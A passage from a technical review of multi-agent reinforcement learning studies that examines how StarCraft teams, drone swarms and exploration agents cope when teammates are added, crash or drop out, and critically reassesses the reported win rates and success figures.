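CORD did best with the mixed armies, but ALMA clearly beat it with Marines. Matsuyama and colleagues suggest that pushing identical units into different roles does more harm than good.

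REFIL did much better than AQMIX with eight units, even though a random group is never larger than the battle it comes from, so practice with missing units seems to help with extra units too. Part of the improvement may come from greater skill, since REFIL also outperformed AQMIX in training. Matsuyama and colleagues trained no reference teams with two or eight units, so the transfer gaps are unknown.

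### Practice battles without further training

*Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* introduces MAICC, a method that lets a team play several practice battles in a new setting without changing the network's weights. Each agent searches a memory of past battles for those that resemble the current one and feeds them into the network along with its own observations. At first, the memory consists mostly of recordings from training. As practice continues, battles from the new setting gradually replace them.

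For the search, one network learns to summarise battles from the whole team's observations and actions. A second network learns to produce similar summaries from what a single agent can observe. The search also favours battles with a high team reward and a high estimated contribution from the agent.

MAICC outperformed HiSSD and every other comparison method in all six test settings, four of which used StarCraft. In the most varied one, it reached an average reward of 14.5 after practice, using both the old recordings and the practice battles. It reached 11.2 with only the recordings and 12.2 with only the practice battles.

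These figures are rewards, not win rates. Under SMAC's default reward, a team can earn 13.7 by killing ten of eleven Marines and losing, so 14.5 could mean frequent wins or many narrow defeats. The tests also draw unit types and numbers at random and average the results, so they support using practice battles in general but don't show whether practice fixes a policy that fails when one unit joins the team.

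### The cost at the original size and the limits of the range

Training on several maps seems to lower win rates on those maps only slightly. HiSSD won 66% at 5 against 6, compared with 72% for the expert team it copied, and slightly outperformed the expert at 9 against 10. MaskMA won 84% at 5 against 6 while also learning ten other maps. The strongest methods that train on that map alone win 90% to 96%, but they learn by playing rather than from recordings, which explains part of the difference. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same network on one battle and on several, with the same amount of data for each, and none of these studies reports that comparison.

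A policy's win rate at one team size in the trained range is a poor guide to its win rate at other sizes, inside or outside that range. HiSSD trained with three to nine Marines. Within that range, it won 99% of battles at 4 against 4 and 5 against 5, but only 35% at 7 against 8. Beyond it, the policy won 98% at 10 against 10 and 86% at 10 against 11. Battles with equal numbers are an especially weak test, because a team can win nearly all of them while being only just strong enough to do so. Adding one enemy to each training battle, with a reference policy for each new battle, would measure brittleness better than another equal battle with more Marines.

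## Drone teams that lose members in flight

A robot team that starts a formation with four members can organise itself around four from the first step, but a team of five that loses a member halfway through a mission has already divided the work among five. The remaining robots may not detect the loss, and the rest of their plan may depend on the missing robot.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) simulated teams of drones that lost members in flight. A policy trained only in teams of five did much worse as drone failures became more frequent. A policy trained in teams of different sizes kept a high success rate, although neither policy had experienced a failure in training.

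### Collecting data from ground sensors

The drones collect measurements from 1 to 36 sensors on the ground, at random but known positions. At every time step, each drone chooses a direction and a speed. Any sensor within 20 metres of a drone sends its data automatically. The mission succeeds if the team reaches every sensor within 500 seconds.

The team earns 10 points for each new sensor. In a step without a new sensor, it loses points equal to the fraction of sensors that remain, so it loses 0.25 points when 9 of 36 remain.

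Each drone observes the relative positions of the 12 nearest uncollected sensors and of up to seven working teammates. The learning method, F-MADDPG, gives every drone a copy of the same entity-based network, which leaves out collected sensors and missing drones. During training, a central network evaluates the whole team's actions.

To simulate failures, Lamenza and colleagues let each working drone break down with probability p after every time step. A broken drone never returns, and it immediately disappears from its teammates' observations. The simulator always keeps at least one drone working.

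### Two policies that had never seen a failure

The central comparison was between a policy trained with five drones in every mission and one trained with a number that varied between missions. Both then flew missions that started with five drones, with p ranging from 0 to 1. The fixed-size policy's success rate fell sharply as p rose, while the other policy's stayed high throughout. The surviving drones could therefore still complete the missions, so having fewer drones can't explain most of the fall.

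Much of that range tests very small teams rather than the loss of one drone. At p = 0.1, a drone has a 35% chance of surviving ten steps, which leaves fewer than two of the five on average. At p = 1, four drones fail after the first step and the fifth flies almost the whole mission alone. Under the fixed-size policy, each drone always had four teammates in training. For a lone drone, the network's summary of its teammates is all zeros, an input this policy had never received.

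Lamenza and colleagues also tested whether training with failures helps. They trained three policies with one to eight drones, each policy at a different failure probability, then tested each one at all three probabilities.

| Failure probability in training | Success at p = 0 | Success at p = 0.0005 | Success at p = 0.002 | Mean completion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.60% | 99.60% | 99.66% | about 31 s |
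| 0.0005 | 99.09% | 99.09% | 98.92% | 36 to 37 s |
| 0.002 | 99.60% | 99.60% | 99.60% | about 33 s |

Training with failures did not consistently help. The policy trained with rare failures was the slowest, but each row comes from a single training run, so the differences between rows may be due to chance.

The success rates are a lenient measure, because the time limit is about 16 times the length of the average mission. Losses were also fairly rare. If a time step lasts one second, a team of five on a 31-second mission loses at least one drone 27% of the time at p = 0.002. Losing one of five drones halfway through should lengthen a mission by about an eighth, which would add only about a second to the average over all missions. The table shows that losses weren't disastrous, but it gives little evidence of how well the survivors reorganised.

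### Why different starting sizes may be enough

Practice with failures added nothing, perhaps because training already included missions that resemble what the surviving drones face. If a team of five has 20 sensors left to collect when one drone fails, each survivor observes three teammates and the nearest uncollected sensors, much as it would at the start of a mission with four drones and 20 sensors. The sensors that the lost drone was heading for are still uncollected, so the survivors can find them without knowing which drone was supposed to go where.

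This works because the drones share perfect information and any drone can do any of the work. A loss would be harder to handle if the survivors learned of it late, or if some sensors needed two drones at once.

How often each team size occurs in training also matters. A mission with eight drones gives the shared network eight times as much experience per step as a mission with one. If all eight sizes are equally common and missions equally long, single drones supply only 1/36 of the experience. Lamenza and colleagues therefore chose a team of N drones with probability proportional to 1/N. Compared with choosing all sizes equally often, this raised the success rate by 9.7 points for single drones and by 3 points on average. Heavy losses leave small teams, so this extra practice probably helps survivors too.

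A fixed-size network with padding also reached a success rate near 100% when it trained on all eight team sizes, so the entity-based network wasn't essential for handling different starting sizes. The padded network learned more slowly, taking 9.8 million steps to reach a stable 90% success rate, compared with 5.3 million for the entity-based network. The padded network flew only missions in which no drones failed.

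Even with varied training, adding a drone sometimes made the team slower. In tests at each team size, a single drone averaged 119 seconds per mission and a pair averaged 149, while four drones averaged 38 seconds and five averaged 46. A good policy shouldn't get slower when a drone joins, because the extra drone could stay out of the way. When the drones observed only their nearest teammate instead of up to seven, the average for five drones fell from 46 to 30 seconds. Unsuccessful missions count as 500 seconds, so a few failures could account for much of these differences.

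### A teammate that crashes without notice

*Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* gives a simple example of an agent that doesn't know its teammate has crashed. Two agents on a 10 by 10 grid have to touch two buttons within 20 steps, and each observes only its own position. Trained with QMIX, they learn to touch one button each. If one agent crashes and stands still, the other touches its own button and then wanders.

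In normal training, the game ends once both agents have reached their buttons, so neither gets much practice at continuing alone. When the agents have trained with crashes, the survivor goes on to the second button. It doesn't need to detect the crash, because heading for the second button does no harm when the partner is working.

In the paper's StarCraft II battles, crashed agents stay on the field and act at random from start to finish. These experiments therefore test a hidden fault rather than the loss of an agent mid-battle.

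The proposed remedy is a "coach", a program that sets the crash rate α, the probability that any given agent is crashed in a training battle. One version keeps α fixed and another raises it steadily. The adaptive version compares the team's performance with a threshold and then sets

α_new = α + ρ(1 − α) if the team reaches the threshold, and α_new = α − ρα if it doesn't,

where ρ is a small step size. With α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.003, a good result raises the crash rate to 0.1027 and a poor one lowers it to 0.0997. The adaptive coach also discards training battles with too many crashed agents. The table compares its teams with plain QMIX teams, which trained without crashes.

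| Battle | QMIX, crash rate 0.01 | Adaptive coach, crash rate 0.01 | QMIX, crash rate 0.10 | Adaptive coach, crash rate 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 67.0% | 88.6% | 56.9% | 79.2% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots a side | 85.3% | 88.0% | 43.6% | 51.7% |
| 8 Marines against 5 Zealots | 94.1% | 94.2% | 71.6% | 81.1% |
| 8 Stalkers against 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 88.6% | 93.9% | 68.6% | 71.3% |

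The coach produced its largest gain, 22 points in win rate, with three Stalkers and a crash rate of 0.01. Only 3% of battles in that setting include a crashed agent, so little of the gain can come from handling crashes. The coach must also have improved the team's ordinary play, which fits the paper's suggestion that harder training can lead to better policies.

With eight agents and a crash rate of 0.10, 57% of battles include at least one crash. Comparing the overall win rates at the two crash rates gives a rough estimate of the win rate in these battles alone. By this estimate, with 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots a side, the plain QMIX team won about 7% of the battles with a crash and the coached team about 20%. With 8 Marines against 5 Zealots, the estimates are 52% and 70%. The Marine battle was designed to give the Marines strength to spare, so that a crash wouldn't make it much harder. This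 extra strength evidently affected the win rate more than the coach did.

Training with crashes helped in this study, although training with failures hadn't helped the drones. The plain QMIX teams had trained at only one size, and a crashed agent still looks like a working teammate. Starting some training battles with fewer units might prepare a team for a missing member, but it wouldn't teach the team to ignore a crashed member that acts at random. The study didn't test training with varied team sizes, so it is unclear how much that would have helped.

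### Credit for shared results

Changes in team membership can also make learning harder. In *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025) attribute this to credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. Suppose two firefighters can put out a fire together, but one leaves to refill its tank. The fire burns itself out, and the team receives a penalty. The firefighter that stayed did the right thing, but its training data now link fighting the fire to a penalty.

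Saleh Abadi and Soh simulated three firefighters and two fires on a 3 by 3 grid. Each agent can fight a fire or do nothing. In one condition, agents sometimes have to stop to refill or repair their equipment before they can fight again. The researchers trained DQN and MAPPO separately in each condition. When agents could become unavailable, the average reward fell significantly and the training error fluctuated more. Training took about 1.2 times as long across the changing conditions.

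These results fit the explanation but don't rule out others. An agent that is refilling can't fight fires, so even a perfectly trained team might earn less reward. Rewards also vary more when agents come and go, which can make the training error noisier even if the method assigns credit correctly.

Saleh Abadi and Soh also cite an older drone study as evidence that learned coordination fails when a team shrinks. In *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Environment Mapping* (2020), Wakilpoor, Martin and colleagues trained three drones to map a grid, with no drones dropping out during training. The full team needed 15.9 steps, but the mission took 24.5 steps when one drone dropped out and 41.8 when two did.

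Those increases are close to what having fewer drones would cause by itself. If the work divides perfectly, two drones need 1.5 times as long as three, or 23.9 steps, and one drone needs 47.7. Wakilpoor and colleagues found nearly the same relationship on a larger grid, where teams of two, four and eight, each trained at its own size, needed 61, 32 and 16 steps. They say they can't separate the effect of a fault in the policy from that of having fewer drones, and they observed the remaining drones moving into the missing drone's area. Drones that drop out partway have already done some of the work, so the averages may still hide some inefficiency, but these averages are weak evidence that the policy is brittle.

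A permanent loss creates another credit problem, which *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls posthumous credit assignment. An agent that sacrifices itself never receives the reward its team earns later, so it has trouble learning that the sacrifice was worthwhile.

In F-MADDPG, a drone also stops receiving rewards when it fails, but Lamenza and colleagues found no evidence that this caused a problem, probably because their drones fail at random, regardless of their actions. Without failures, an action is worth r + γV, where r is the next reward, γ is the discount factor and V is the estimated value of the rest of the mission. If a drone fails with probability p, the action is worth roughly r + γ(1 − p)V. At p = 0.002, this reduces the weight of future rewards by 0.2% for every action. By contrast, when a Marine dies because it drew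 fire for its teammates, its action caused the death, so cutting off later rewards would penalize that action specifically.

### Agents that leave and return

A method that measures each agent's own contribution avoids part of the credit problem. Liu, Ballotta and colleagues (2026), in *Submodular Policy Learning for Distributed Task Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, trained five agents to explore a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each agent senses a block of 3 by 3 cells. Their method, SubMAPL, scores every possible action of an agent by

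the value of the whole team's actions − the value of the teammates' actions alone.

If an agent senses nine new cells and a teammate is already sensing six of them, the agent gets credit for three. Without the teammate, it would get credit for all nine. The calculation gives a sensible result for any number of agents.

Liu, Ballotta and colleagues also prove that, in tasks like this one, the method achieves at least a third of the best possible total, minus an error term that grows when membership changes make the best actions harder to track. The proof assumes that the policies keep learning as agents come and go. In the experiments, the policies trained with a fixed team of five and didn't change afterwards, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover those tests.

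In the first test, three of the five agents disappeared at step 700 of 2,000 and returned at step 1,300. SubMAPL's average coverage over the whole test was 96.3%. This is less impressive than it sounds because coverage never decreases, so the team must have covered at least 89% before the three agents disappeared to average that much.

In the second, more demanding test, one agent stayed throughout, while each of the other four took part only during a random interval. SubMAPL covered 99.9% of the grid's weighted value by the end and reached 95% after 580 steps on average. The strongest competitor, which kept learning during the test, needed 904 steps. REINFORCE, a standard method that also trained with five agents but rewarded them for the team's total, covered 44%. It also did poorly in the first test, so its low score may reflect weak training more than an inability to handle changes in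 membership.

SubMAPL's agents coped with losing teammates even though they had never trained in a smaller team. Each agent observes only the cells next to it, its rough location, its last action and at most two teammates within two cells. If five agents are spread evenly over the grid, an agent has no teammate in view about 90% of the time, so losing three teammates barely changes what it observes.

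All these agents return with the policies they had before. Newcomers that behave differently are harder to handle. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests learning agents with varying types of teammates in a SMAC battle of 5 against 6. Results almost always varied more when more of the teammates could change, and the paper concludes that current approaches don't yet generalise well to new teammates. The greater variation could also be because some combinations of teammates are stronger than others.

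The teams that coped best had two advantages. After a loss, the survivors' observations still resembled ones from training, because they had either practised in teams of many sizes or always observed few teammates. Any survivor could also take over the remaining work. The drones trained only in teams of five lacked the first advantage, as did the agent left alone with two buttons. In an even StarCraft battle, the survivors can't fully replace a lost unit's firepower, so even a team that has practised with crashes loses most battles in which a unit crashes.
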